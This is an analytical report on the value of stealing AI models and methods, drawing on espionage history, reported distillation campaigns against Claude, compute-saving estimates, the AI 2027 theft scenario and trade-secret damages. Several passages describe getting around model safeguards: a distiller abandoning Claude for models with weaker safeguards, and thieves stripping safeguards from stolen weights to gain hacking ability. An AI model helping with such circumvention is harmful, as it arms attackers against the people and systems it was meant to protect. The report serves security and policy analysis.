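Robert Farley, a scholar of military affairs, objected that China might trail the United States in stealth but led everyone else. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli answered that second place can be worth little in a contest between aircraft and radar, where a small defect reveals the plane. Their answer is reasonable for judging who would win a battle, but Farley's point is stronger for estimating the value of theft, which depends on what fighter China would have built without stolen designs. Even if the J-20 is worse than the F-22, those designs could have helped China build it ten years sooner.

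James Anderson, a former senior Pentagon official, thinks espionage did save China time and resources on the J-20, according to The National Interest's *China's J-20 Stealth Fighter*, but the article gives no figure. Gilli and Gilli accept that stolen designs are better than none. They describe China's cost advantage as only 14% to 20%, but the prices they quote, $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply 16% to 30%. A difference in the price of each plane is also weak evidence of savings in development.

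In Gady (2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that China can't steal its way to military superiority. Political scientists also told them that a determined enough government will succeed. They replied that some skills take a long time to learn however much a country wants them, and pointed to Chinese fighter engines, which were still failing ground tests after decades of work. That evidence is now dated, because China has since built J-20s in large numbers and unveiled a second stealth fighter, making a good deal of progress despite lasting difficulty.

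### How far the cases apply to AI

Stolen weights avoid most of the problems that delayed Tupolev. Every copy is identical to the original, and a thief with suitable chips can run it without manufacturing anything. Adapting the model to a different kind of chip is the nearest equivalent to converting inches into millimetres, and it took AMD's engineers weeks for DeepSeek's V4. A thief could therefore start using stolen weights in far less time than the years states needed to copy bombers and fighters.

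Training methods are closer to what Fuchs supplied. A rival that steals them can learn which approach works and which experiments to skip, but it still has to train the model. Some of the skill this takes is tacit, such as knowing when a run that looks unhealthy will recover. That skill is probably quicker to acquire than skill in casting turbine blades, because engineers can copy training code exactly and test many ideas within days. Problems that appear only in the largest runs take longer to learn about.

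The need for large computing clusters is the closest parallel to the older cases. A rival can steal the plans for a data centre over the internet, but not the tens of thousands of chips it needs, just as Soviet spies couldn't supply the uranium their country's bomb programme needed. If a lack of chips is holding the rival back, better methods help only to the extent that they reduce the number it needs.

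The table sets out what each case shows about time.

| Case | What the thief obtained | What still took time | Estimated time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | Design and research information | Uranium, reactors and checking | Six months to two years |
| Soviet copy of the B-29 | Three complete aircraft | Materials, engines and suppliers | No reliable estimate |
| East German industry | About 190,000 items over two decades | Production and further research | No figure in years; without espionage, the ratio of Eastern to Western productivity would have been 13.3% lower |
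| Chinese J-20 | Designs and a wrecked aircraft | Engines, software and integration | No reliable estimate |
| Soviet submarine propellers | Manufacturing information | Precise milling machines | Little or none until it had the machines |

The East German entry is a difference in productivity, so it can't be averaged with the two years saved at the top of the table. The usable estimates range from almost no time saved, where the thief lacked a machine or material it needed, to about two years. The only direct estimates in that range are for atomic bomb espionage.

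A rival that is only 6.9 months behind cannot save two years, so it looks safer to carry over the proportion of the lag that espionage removed. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after August 1945. If espionage saved it six months to two years, it would otherwise have taken four and a half to six years, so the theft cut the lag by between 11% and 33%. For a lag of 6.9 months, the same proportions give a saving of 0.8 to 2.3 months.

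A third is probably too low for stolen weights. A rival that gets them running in two months erases 4.9 months of the same lag, because it skips the stage that corresponds to building the reactors and making the plutonium. The bomb is a better comparison for stolen methods, but a third could still be too high or too low. A rival with idle chips and good engineers might make up more than a third of its lag, while one waiting a year for chips might gain nothing until they arrive.

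## What does large-scale copying of model answers show about theft value?

The best public evidence from the AI industry comes from distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a competitor's model. A distiller gets some of what a thief of the weights would get, such as better coding or reasoning, without having the weights. Every answer comes from a server that the owner or its cloud partner runs, so the owner can count at least some of them. Analysts rarely have even that much data when they value other kinds of theft.

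### The campaigns of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in breach of its terms of service. An exchange is a request and the model's answer. Anthropic attributed over 150,000 to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. All three wanted skills that Claude was unusually good at, such as writing software and using tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which supplies the scores that reinforcement learning needs. The same month, OpenAI told members of a House committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, according to Defense One (2026).

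Anthropic said in a letter to two senators dated 10 June that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had run a larger campaign, with more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They called distillation the core of the development strategy of Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai. They also wrote that it had significantly shortened development and cut costs, but gave no figure for either.

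Two days later Anthropic published new counts in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026*. The Alibaba figure for May to July comes from The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (June letter) | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba (September report) | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
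| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

Companies used many of these exchanges for purposes other than collecting training examples. Over ten days in June, Z.ai used most of its 3 million exchanges to clean up material it had already taken from Claude. Moonshot passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its Kimi model's, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Reselling Claude's answers this way gives a company a better product immediately, whether or not it trains on them.

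Alibaba did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the June letter. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the American accusations groundless on 9 September and threatened countermeasures. The ministry described distillation as common practice and said that American companies distil Chinese models too. The foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). In June, the state-run Global Times had quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accusing Anthropic of kicking away the ladder (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic's September report accuses SenseTime of distillation as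 well.

The ministry is right that the practice runs both ways. Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, cites the American company Thinking Machines, which used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model. This was legal because Moonshot had published that model's weights, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid the equivalent use of their models. A model learns as much from distillation with permission as without it, so authorised distillation also helps to estimate the value of the unauthorised kind.

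The advisory is better evidence that distillation took place than of how much it contributed to any one model. The agencies list Grok 4 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek had released V3 and R1 by early 2025, before Grok 4 came out that July and GPT-5 that August, so the American models could only have helped with later versions. The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data acquired by distillation. DeepSeek had said that the figure excluded earlier research on data, and the agencies don't estimate what the missing data was worth.

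### From exchanges to tokens

To compare the campaigns with known training sets, an analyst has to convert exchanges into tokens. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, did this for the first campaigns in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens in total. MiniMax took almost four fifths of them:

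| Company | Exchanges | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |

The total is only 1% to 3% of the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. But developers mainly use distilled answers for supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model is trained to imitate good examples, and this takes far less text than pretraining. Olmo 3, a model from Lambert's institute, used 20 billion tokens at this stage. Epoch AI estimates that the set used to distil R1 into smaller models had about 4 billion tokens, based on 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each.

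*Adversarial Distillation*, a June 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts R1's fine-tuning set at 6.4 billion tokens. It claims that the copied tokens would exceed this by orders of magnitude even if divided among the three companies. When the tokens are split according to Anthropic's counts for each company, MiniMax got 20 to 51 times as many as R1's set contains, Moonshot got 5 to 13 times as many, and DeepSeek got fewer than were in R1's set, which it had already made for itself.

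Lambert therefore expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model, but thought the amounts taken by the other two could meaningfully improve post-training. He also warned that quantity is a crude measure, because researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher model's answers makes the student model worse.

The conversion works less well for the later campaigns. At the same rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, at least 75 times Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. Alibaba may have collected that much, its average exchange may have been much shorter, or much of the traffic may have been grading and cleaning. Without data on the lengths and purposes of the exchanges, the token estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

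### How much computing distillation saves

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that distillation might let a developer reach a given level of broad capability with several times less computing power. It described the evidence as patchy and as only weak support for this estimate.

Part of that evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The table shows their scores on competition mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond).

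| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept 86% of R1's score on MATH, but only 36% on AIME and 47% on GPQA Diamond, a four-option test on which random guessing gets 25% of questions right. MATH alone would therefore overstate how much of R1's ability the model kept. Epoch AI estimated that distillation cut the pretraining computation needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA, but by orders of magnitude on MATH.

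Single benchmarks exaggerate the saving because a distiller can concentrate on the skill being tested. A small model can learn to solve familiar kinds of mathematics problems from a few hundred thousand worked examples, but its knowledge of chemistry does not improve. A rival that wants a general replacement for the teacher has to match it in every subject, which takes far more computing.

Epoch AI therefore looked for cases where the student did well across many tests. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models are noticeably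 worse at recalling facts. The first case measures a saving in training tokens and the second a saving in model size, so they can't be combined exactly. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing but doesn't close it.

Reinforcement learning further limits the saving, because generating the model's own attempts is the most expensive part of that stage, and a competitor's answers can't replace them. In a later essay, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that distillation matters less as developers do more reinforcement learning. He thinks it helps most when a developer enters a new field and needs a first set of good examples.

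The US agencies wrote that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect. It became public only about five weeks before Moonshot announced K3, which would leave time for some late fine-tuning but little else. The agencies may have unpublished evidence, but even if they are right about the data, the short interval makes a large contribution unlikely.

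### The experiment that would settle it

According to CNAS, a direct measurement would require training a Chinese developer's model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without, and comparing the results. Researchers would need the developer's starting model, its private training data and the distilled answers, which are scattered across several American providers. No outside analyst has any of these. CNAS adds that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that the result might not apply to newer methods of distillation.

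The cost could be lower if the distilled data enters only during post-training, because researchers could pretrain one model and then post-train two versions of it. If the developer also used distilled text in pretraining, as CNAS thinks some do, the researchers would have to pay for two full training runs.

To measure theft value, the experiment would also need to give the second version the best substitute data the company could have obtained for the same money and in the same time. A company that couldn't distil would write examples itself, buy them, or generate them with a model anyone can download. Leaving the second version without a substitute would therefore make distillation look more valuable than it is.

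Comparing finished Chinese and American models doesn't show how much copying helped. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles. Chinese companies could have produced this pattern by distilling the skills that are easiest to copy, or by putting their limited computing into the skills that customers pay for.

### Would companies distil if it didn't pay?

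CNAS has no direct measurement of the benefit, so it infers it from the companies' behaviour. It reasons that they are competent and compete in a ruthless market, so it would be "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation were not benefiting them.

The inference is sound but sets only a low minimum. If MiniMax paid $10 per million tokens, its 130 to 325 billion tokens would have cost $1.3 million to $3.3 million, or about 1% to 2% of the $142 million it spent on research computing in the first three quarters of 2025. A sensible company would spend that much for a chance at a small improvement in its next model. It would also have to consider the risk of sanctions or of losing American suppliers, so MiniMax probably expected to gain more than the price of the tokens. But this reasoning does not raise the minimum from a few million dollars to hundreds of millions.

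Repeated copying is stronger evidence of value, because the company has already seen the results of its first attempt. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot in February and 23 million for May to July. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, and some of the later exchanges served customers, but Moonshot evidently hadn't concluded that copying Claude was a waste of effort.

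CNAS offers three other kinds of support. It cites a researcher at Fudan University and a former ByteDance engineer, whose remarks suggest that distillation is widespread but don't measure what it achieves. It also cites Epoch AI's results on particular benchmarks, which are the kind most likely to exaggerate. Finally, it notes that China's industry for supplying expert training data is relatively undeveloped, and suggests that developers may rely on distillation instead.

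That last observation could equally mean that nobody in China has built such an industry because distillation is cheaper. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that Chinese suppliers would meet the demand if it appeared, and that losing access to American models would set some companies back only temporarily. Distillation would then help only until the substitute arrived, just as a stolen method helps only until the thief would have discovered it anyway. The article also predicts that large technology companies would suffer least, because they have plenty of their own data. Yet Alibaba, one of the largest, has by far the highest count of exchanges. A company may use a cheap source heavily even if it could manage without it, so the number of exchanges is a poor measure of dependence.

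### What stolen weights would add

A rival that can distil a model gains less from stealing its weights, because the theft adds only what distillation can't transfer:

*added value of the weights = thief's outcome with the weights − thief's outcome with distillation*

Suppose a rival would have to spend $500 million on computing to build a model equivalent to the stolen one without distillation. The next table assumes that distillation can produce a true equivalent and ignores the few million dollars the answers would cost.

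| Reduction in computing from distillation | Cost of building an equivalent | Saving from distillation | Further saving from stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | $0 | $500 million |
| 1.5-fold | $333 million | $167 million | $333 million |
| 3-fold | $167 million | $333 million | $167 million |
| 6-fold | $83 million | $417 million | $83 million |

If distillation cuts a rival's costs to a third, an analyst who ignores it values the stolen weights at three times what they add. Dividing by three corrects this, but only for cost figures that don't already reflect distillation. MiniMax's and Z.ai's actual spending may well reflect it, in which case dividing by three would count the same saving twice.

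The 6.9-month lag used earlier needs no correction if the rival was already distilling, because it reflects how far behind Chinese models are when their developers can learn from American ones. If American companies stopped distillation, the rival might fall further behind, and stealing weights would then close a larger gap. A developer that blocks distillation therefore has more reason to protect its weights.

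The assumption that a distilled copy is equivalent to the original is generous. In an April memo on distillation, the White House science office wrote that copied models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted by Asia Times. But *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports students that outperform their teachers. A distiller can match the original, but it needs a strong model of its own and has to do its own reinforcement learning. Someone who steals the weights immediately gets the results of the owner's reinforcement learning, along with the factual knowledge that small distilled models tend to lose.

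Safeguards can also stop a distiller. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities, gave up when safeguards degraded the results, and turned to models whose safeguards it considered weaker. A thief with Fable's weights could try to remove the safeguards. A distiller also can't query a model that its owner keeps private. The Next Web reports that all seven Chinese laboratories in Anthropic's September report targeted generally available models rather than Mythos.

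Stolen weights also make distillation easier. The thief can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, which is more informative than the finished answer. Lambert says commercial services don't expose these probabilities in the form needed. The thief can also generate as many answers as its chips allow. On the earlier assumptions, 1,000 H100s running the five-trillion-weight model could generate 400 billion tokens, the top of Lambert's range for the first three campaigns, in 22 days for about $1.4 million.

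## When does theft give abilities the thief could not build?

Replacement cost fails for a thief like the state with 2,000 chips, because the $140 million training run it avoids was never going to happen. The state's real gain could be far smaller, if it only wants better translations, or far larger, if the model helps its spies read a neighbour's military plans. A better estimate compares what the thief can do:

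*ability gained = tasks completed with the stolen model − tasks completed with the best alternative, over a stated period*

The best alternative is whatever the thief could realistically have used, such as an open-weight model, a paid service or human experts. The period is normally the number of months the theft saves the thief.

### A weak actor with a leading model

Suppose a small government can use a stolen model for three months before an equally good open-weight model appears. The table uses invented numbers for that period.

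| Task | Attempts | Completed with a free model | Completed with the stolen model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising documents | 100,000 | 98,000 | 99,000 | 1,000 |
| Repairing government software | 1,000 | 500 | 700 | 200 |
| Large engineering projects | 20 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The extra 1,000 summaries are worth little, because officials could have read those documents themselves. The five engineering projects may be worth more than everything else in the table, because the government couldn't have finished any of them before the theft. Summaries and engineering projects can't sensibly be measured in a common unit, so the estimate has to remain a list of tasks, with a judgement about which ones matter.

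On long tasks, a small difference in reliability can become a large difference in ability. Suppose a task has 20 steps and any mistake makes it fail. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 36% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82%.

A thief that can check the results may be able to make up this difference by running a cheaper model several times. In June 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that one index placed Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at about a fifth of the running cost. If the free model in the example also costs a fifth as much to run as the stolen one, the thief can try it five times for the price of one attempt with the stolen model. If the attempts fail independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the five succeeds. The stolen model therefore adds most when the thief gets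 only one try or can't tell a good result from a bad one.

### Abilities the owner restricts

Theft can also give a rich thief abilities it couldn't have bought. Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos model, which Axios called the most dangerous in the world for cyberattacks, so even a government with billions of dollars might be unable to buy that level of hacking ability from Anthropic or anyone else.

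The comparison has to include any public version of the model, which may do most of the same work but refuse dangerous requests. Suppose a thief wants to complete 100 cybersecurity tasks, and the stolen model could do all of them with its safeguards removed. The public version does 50 and refuses the rest, and a free model could do 20 of those it refuses. The theft then adds 30 tasks. Ignoring the free model would raise the estimate to 50, and ignoring both would raise it to 100. A thief who can't remove the safeguards gains very little.

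These abilities don't stay exclusive for long, and a thief that could deploy Mythos quickly would probably have gained a few months. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away. Axios went further and described the worrying capabilities as already available to download. If that was right, stealing Mythos would have added almost nothing. But in October Epoch AI still put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on its cyber index.

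Outsiders can also struggle to tell what a rival could build without stealing. The Japanese company Sakana AI says its Fugu Ultra system reaches the level of Mythos by switching between publicly available models. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers might well have very good models they haven't shown anyone. An analyst who compares Mythos only with published Chinese models could therefore overstate what China would gain from stealing it.

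A stolen model supplies skill, so it helps most with tasks where skill is all the thief lacks. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander expects hacking to be one of the first AI skills to matter in geopolitics, partly because it needs no laboratory supplies. If a task also needs rare materials or special equipment, a thief who has the model but not these may be no closer to completing it.

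### When defenders have the same model

Defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before a thief exploits them. Suppose a set of networks has 100 flaws that the stolen model could find, 20 of which a free model could also find. If nobody fixes any, the theft gives the thief 80 more flaws to exploit. Now suppose defenders fix 80% of the flaws before the thief starts, including 80% of those the free model could find. The thief can then exploit 20 flaws with the stolen model and four with the free one, so the theft adds only 16.

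This holds only if defenders can act on what they learn. A hospital may know that its old equipment is unsafe and still take years to replace it. If defenders fix only 20% of the flaws, the theft still adds 64.

The thief's advantage also depends on timing. When a thief takes an unreleased model, the owner may be the only defender that has it. The owner can give other defenders access while the thief is still getting its copy to work, and a two-month delay could be enough to fix the worst flaws. Restricting access can instead help the thief. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by shutting off access for everyone, according to Axios. A thief with the weights could have kept using the models after legitimate users lost access.

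For some uses, a stolen model gives a government the same ability whether or not its adversaries have the model too. Examples include monitoring its own citizens and designing better aircraft.

### A strong rival with a research model

The Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the greatest risk to American interests is the theft of models that companies use internally, including those that speed up AI research. A strong rival could eventually build such a model, but it can't buy one today because nobody sells them.

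A research speed-up is how many times faster AI research proceeds with a model's help than without it. What the rival gains is:

*extra progress = (speed-up from the stolen model − speed-up from the rival's own model) × months used*

If the stolen model speeds up research by a factor of 1.5 and the rival's own model by a factor of 1.3, using the stolen one for twelve months gains the rival (1.5 − 1.3) × 12 = 2.4 months of progress, measured at the pace of researchers without AI. The rival would need about 1.8 months to make the same progress with its own model.

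The gain from stealing a model depends on how much the rival's own models already help. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of how AI might develop, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) write that China could raise its research speed by nearly 50% by stealing a model that multiplies research speed by 1.5. That is right only if China's own models are almost no help. If they already multiply research speed by 1.3, the increase is about 15%.

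Kokotajlo and colleagues also apply the speed-up only to better methods, which they think account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which a stolen model doesn't provide. If so, 2.4 extra months of progress in methods would advance the rival's AI overall by about 1.2 months.

Real speed-ups are hard to measure. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than this figure suggests, because computing and the tasks that are hardest to automate hold it back. Over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog objected that measures of work done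 by AI ignore how AI changes what work a company does. For example, a researcher with agents may order ten extra checks that would never have been worth a colleague's time.

METR's estimate for Anthropic is closer to what the formula needs. According to Globaia's summary, METR thought that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. That would be a speed-up of about 1.8 relative to the earlier period, when researchers already had some help from AI. A rival whose own model gave a speed-up of 1.3 would gain six months of progress from using the stolen model for a year. But METR would not have been surprised if the pace had risen only 1.3-fold or as much as threefold. If AI again accounted for 80% of the increase, the rival would gain between zero and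 almost 16 months.

### Scarce chips and compounding

Running a stolen research model takes up chips that could otherwise run experiments. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of AI output a day at list prices. At that rate, 500 researchers working 250 days a year would use more than $75 million worth. A rival would pay less than that to run its own copy.

Tadepalli's equation gives an estimate of the effect on research. In it, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If the stolen model takes 10% of the rival's chips away from experiments, research slows by about 5%. The effective speed-up falls from 1.5 to 1.43, and the gain over a year falls from 2.4 months to 1.6. If the model takes 27% of the chips, the gain disappears. The rival could save chips by training a smaller model on the stolen one's answers, as the Cipher Brief article suggests, but the smaller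 model would probably be a worse researcher.

Compounding can increase the gain. Suppose each month of progress raises a model's speed-up by 0.05, because the better methods go into its next version. If the rival can improve the stolen model this way, a year's gain rises from 2.4 months to 3.3.

But if the rival can improve only its own model, compounding makes the theft worth less. The stolen model stays at 1.5, and the rival's own model catches up with it in under three months. By the end of the year, the theft has gained the rival only about half a month.

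| Assumption | Extra progress in a year |
|---|---|
| Both models stay the same | 2.4 months |
| The rival takes two months to deploy the stolen model | 2.0 months |
| The stolen model takes 10% of the chips from experiments | 1.6 months |
| The rival can improve the stolen model | 3.3 months |
| The rival can improve only its own model | 0.5 months |

In its strongest form, compounding would mean that a model designs its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that AI is already speeding up the company's work, but that AI has not yet reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

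### What TasteVal measures

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. Each model worked on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training text. The model decided what to try, and a separate coding agent, the same one every time, ran the experiments on a single H100 for up to 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts, at least two for each problem, also directed this agent under the same limits.

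Each model was compared with the best expert attempt at each problem. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and the model reached the same score in 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), although it refused one of the problems.

The 2.3 is far too high to put straight into the formula, because it describes how efficiently the model used computing for experiments, and research has other inputs. It would imply that a rival with no research model of its own would gain (2.3 − 1) × 12 = 15.6 months of progress in a year. Opus 5.5 also gained much more in efficiency than in results. With the full 40 hours, its final scores were only 14% better than the experts'.

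Tadepalli's equation implies that if experiments become 2.3 times as efficient and nothing else changes, research goes roughly 2.3^0.45 = 1.45 times as fast. The ends of the interval around 2.3 give speedups of 1.06 and 1.94. These figures assume that the result carries over to a frontier laboratory, where researchers run many large experiments at once and often have no quick, reliable measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop wasn't statistically significant.

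TasteVal also doesn't test whether models can decide which problems are worth solving. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer in *TASTE*, where they asked models to choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. The models in TasteVal also invented little. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model examine 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a genuinely new component.

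Still, the results can be used to compare a stolen model with a rival's own. GLM 5.3 scored 0.59 and Kimi K3 0.45, so Opus 5.5 was about four to five times as efficient as these Chinese models. A company with good human experts would gain less, because it could let them choose the experiments, and they score up to 1.0. The stolen model would also fall behind quickly. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and at that rate the owner's newest model would be four times as efficient as the stolen one after six months.

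### The theft of Agent-2 in AI 2027

In the *AI 2027* scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain competes with a Chinese one called DeepCent, which is about six months behind. In January 2027 OpenBrain has an unreleased model, Agent-2, that triples the speed of its research into better methods. China steals the weights in February, and DeepCent gets them running efficiently within about a month. By August, the two companies compare as follows:

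| | OpenBrain | DeepCent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI computing | 20% | 10% |
| Research speed-up | 25 | 10 |
| Position | In the lead | Two months behind |

DeepCent has made full use of the stolen model. It has deployed the model, trained it further and raised its own research speed-up from about 3 to 10. But OpenBrain has twice as much computing power and started with Agent-2 working well, and by March it has built a better model, Agent-3. After the theft, the American government helps OpenBrain tighten its security, so DeepCent never gets Agent-3's weights, though it does learn about the design. Dean expects a lead in research speed-up to compound, as it does in the story.

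OpenBrain's two-month lead over China in August represents more research than its original six-month lead. When OpenBrain's speed-up was between 1.5 and 2, a six-month lead represented 9 to 12 months of unaided progress in methods. Its speed-up goes from 10 in June to 25 in August, so the two-month lead represents between 20 and 50 months. Without the theft, DeepCent would presumably have been even further behind.

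Russia gains less from espionage in the scenario. Its spies routinely steal methods from American companies, but Russia has no notable AI project that could use them.

### How plausible is the scenario?

The main objection is that AI can't speed up research this much without more chips. As Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, summarises it, researchers have to run experiments to find out which methods work, and experiments take computing. More intelligent researchers might choose better experiments, but the sceptics think this would help only once AI was already better than human researchers. Alexander replies that there are many small ways to go faster with the same chips, and that these add up and then compound. He also points out that most of the AI researchers the team asked said they would work somewhat faster with many AI assistants and no extra computing, but this is weak support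 for a 25-fold speed-up.

TasteVal gives some support to Alexander's side, since the best models now choose experiments more efficiently than experts do, at least on small, well-defined problems. If the sceptics are right anyway, a stolen research model is worth less than the scenario suggests, and a rival's own chips matter more. If Alexander is right, the stolen model is worth more to the thief, but OpenBrain's newer models are also worth more to OpenBrain. In either case, DeepCent stays behind because it has half as many chips as OpenBrain and an older model.

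Some of the scenario's assumptions have proved fairly accurate. It assumed China would be six months behind the United States in mid-2026. That June, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks estimated the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Stanford's AI Index suggested instead that Chinese models had largely closed the quality gap, while some analysts doubted that good test scores meant China had solved its shortage of computing power.

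The scenario's chip count for China seems too high. *AI 2027* gives the country 3 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, while ChinaTalk counted 1.8 million that spring, excluding chips rented abroad. The scenario also has China pool nearly all its AI computing in one project by August 2027. If Chinese companies kept competing for chips instead, the one that received Agent-2 would have far fewer to run it on, and its speed-up would probably be well below 10.

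The dates are even less certain. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they described. In the slow case, the six months between the theft and August would become two and a half years, giving DeepCent much longer to use Agent-2 but also much longer to build something similar itself.

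## How do courts put a price on stolen technology?

Courts have an easier job than forecasters, because the theft has already happened and witnesses can describe what the thief did with the material. But courts still have to decide what the thief would have done without it, and avoid counting the same gain twice. American judges have dealt with these problems for decades in trade-secret cases. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Model weights, training code and unpublished methods can qualify.

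### The legal measures

Nearly all American states have adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also covers trade secret theft. Under both, an owner can recover its actual loss and the thief's unjust enrichment, as Law360's *7th Circ. Ruling Muddies Split on Trade Secret Damages* (2024) explains. Actual loss usually means the profits the owner lost because of the theft. Unjust enrichment is the thief's gain, which courts measure by the thief's profits from the secret or by its avoided costs, meaning what it would have spent to develop the secret independently.

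A court can instead award a reasonable royalty, the licence fee a willing owner and a willing user would have agreed on. It may also limit damages to a head-start period, the time the thief would have needed to develop the technology lawfully.

Suppose a company steals a model and sells access to it for a year at a profit of $10 million a month. The company could instead have built an equivalent in six months for $50 million and then earned the same monthly profit. The model's owner loses $8 million a month while the company is selling access.

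| Measure | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's lost profits | 6 months × $8 million | $48 million |
| Thief's profits in the head-start period | 6 months × $10 million | $60 million |
| Avoided development cost | Cost of building an equivalent | $50 million |
| Reasonable royalty | Between the owner's loss and the thief's total gain | $48 million to $110 million |

The thief gains $110 million in total. It makes $120 million in the year with the stolen model. Without the model, it would have spent $50 million and made $60 million in the second half of the year, leaving $10 million. The head-start profits and the avoided cost also add up to $110 million, so together they equal theft value.

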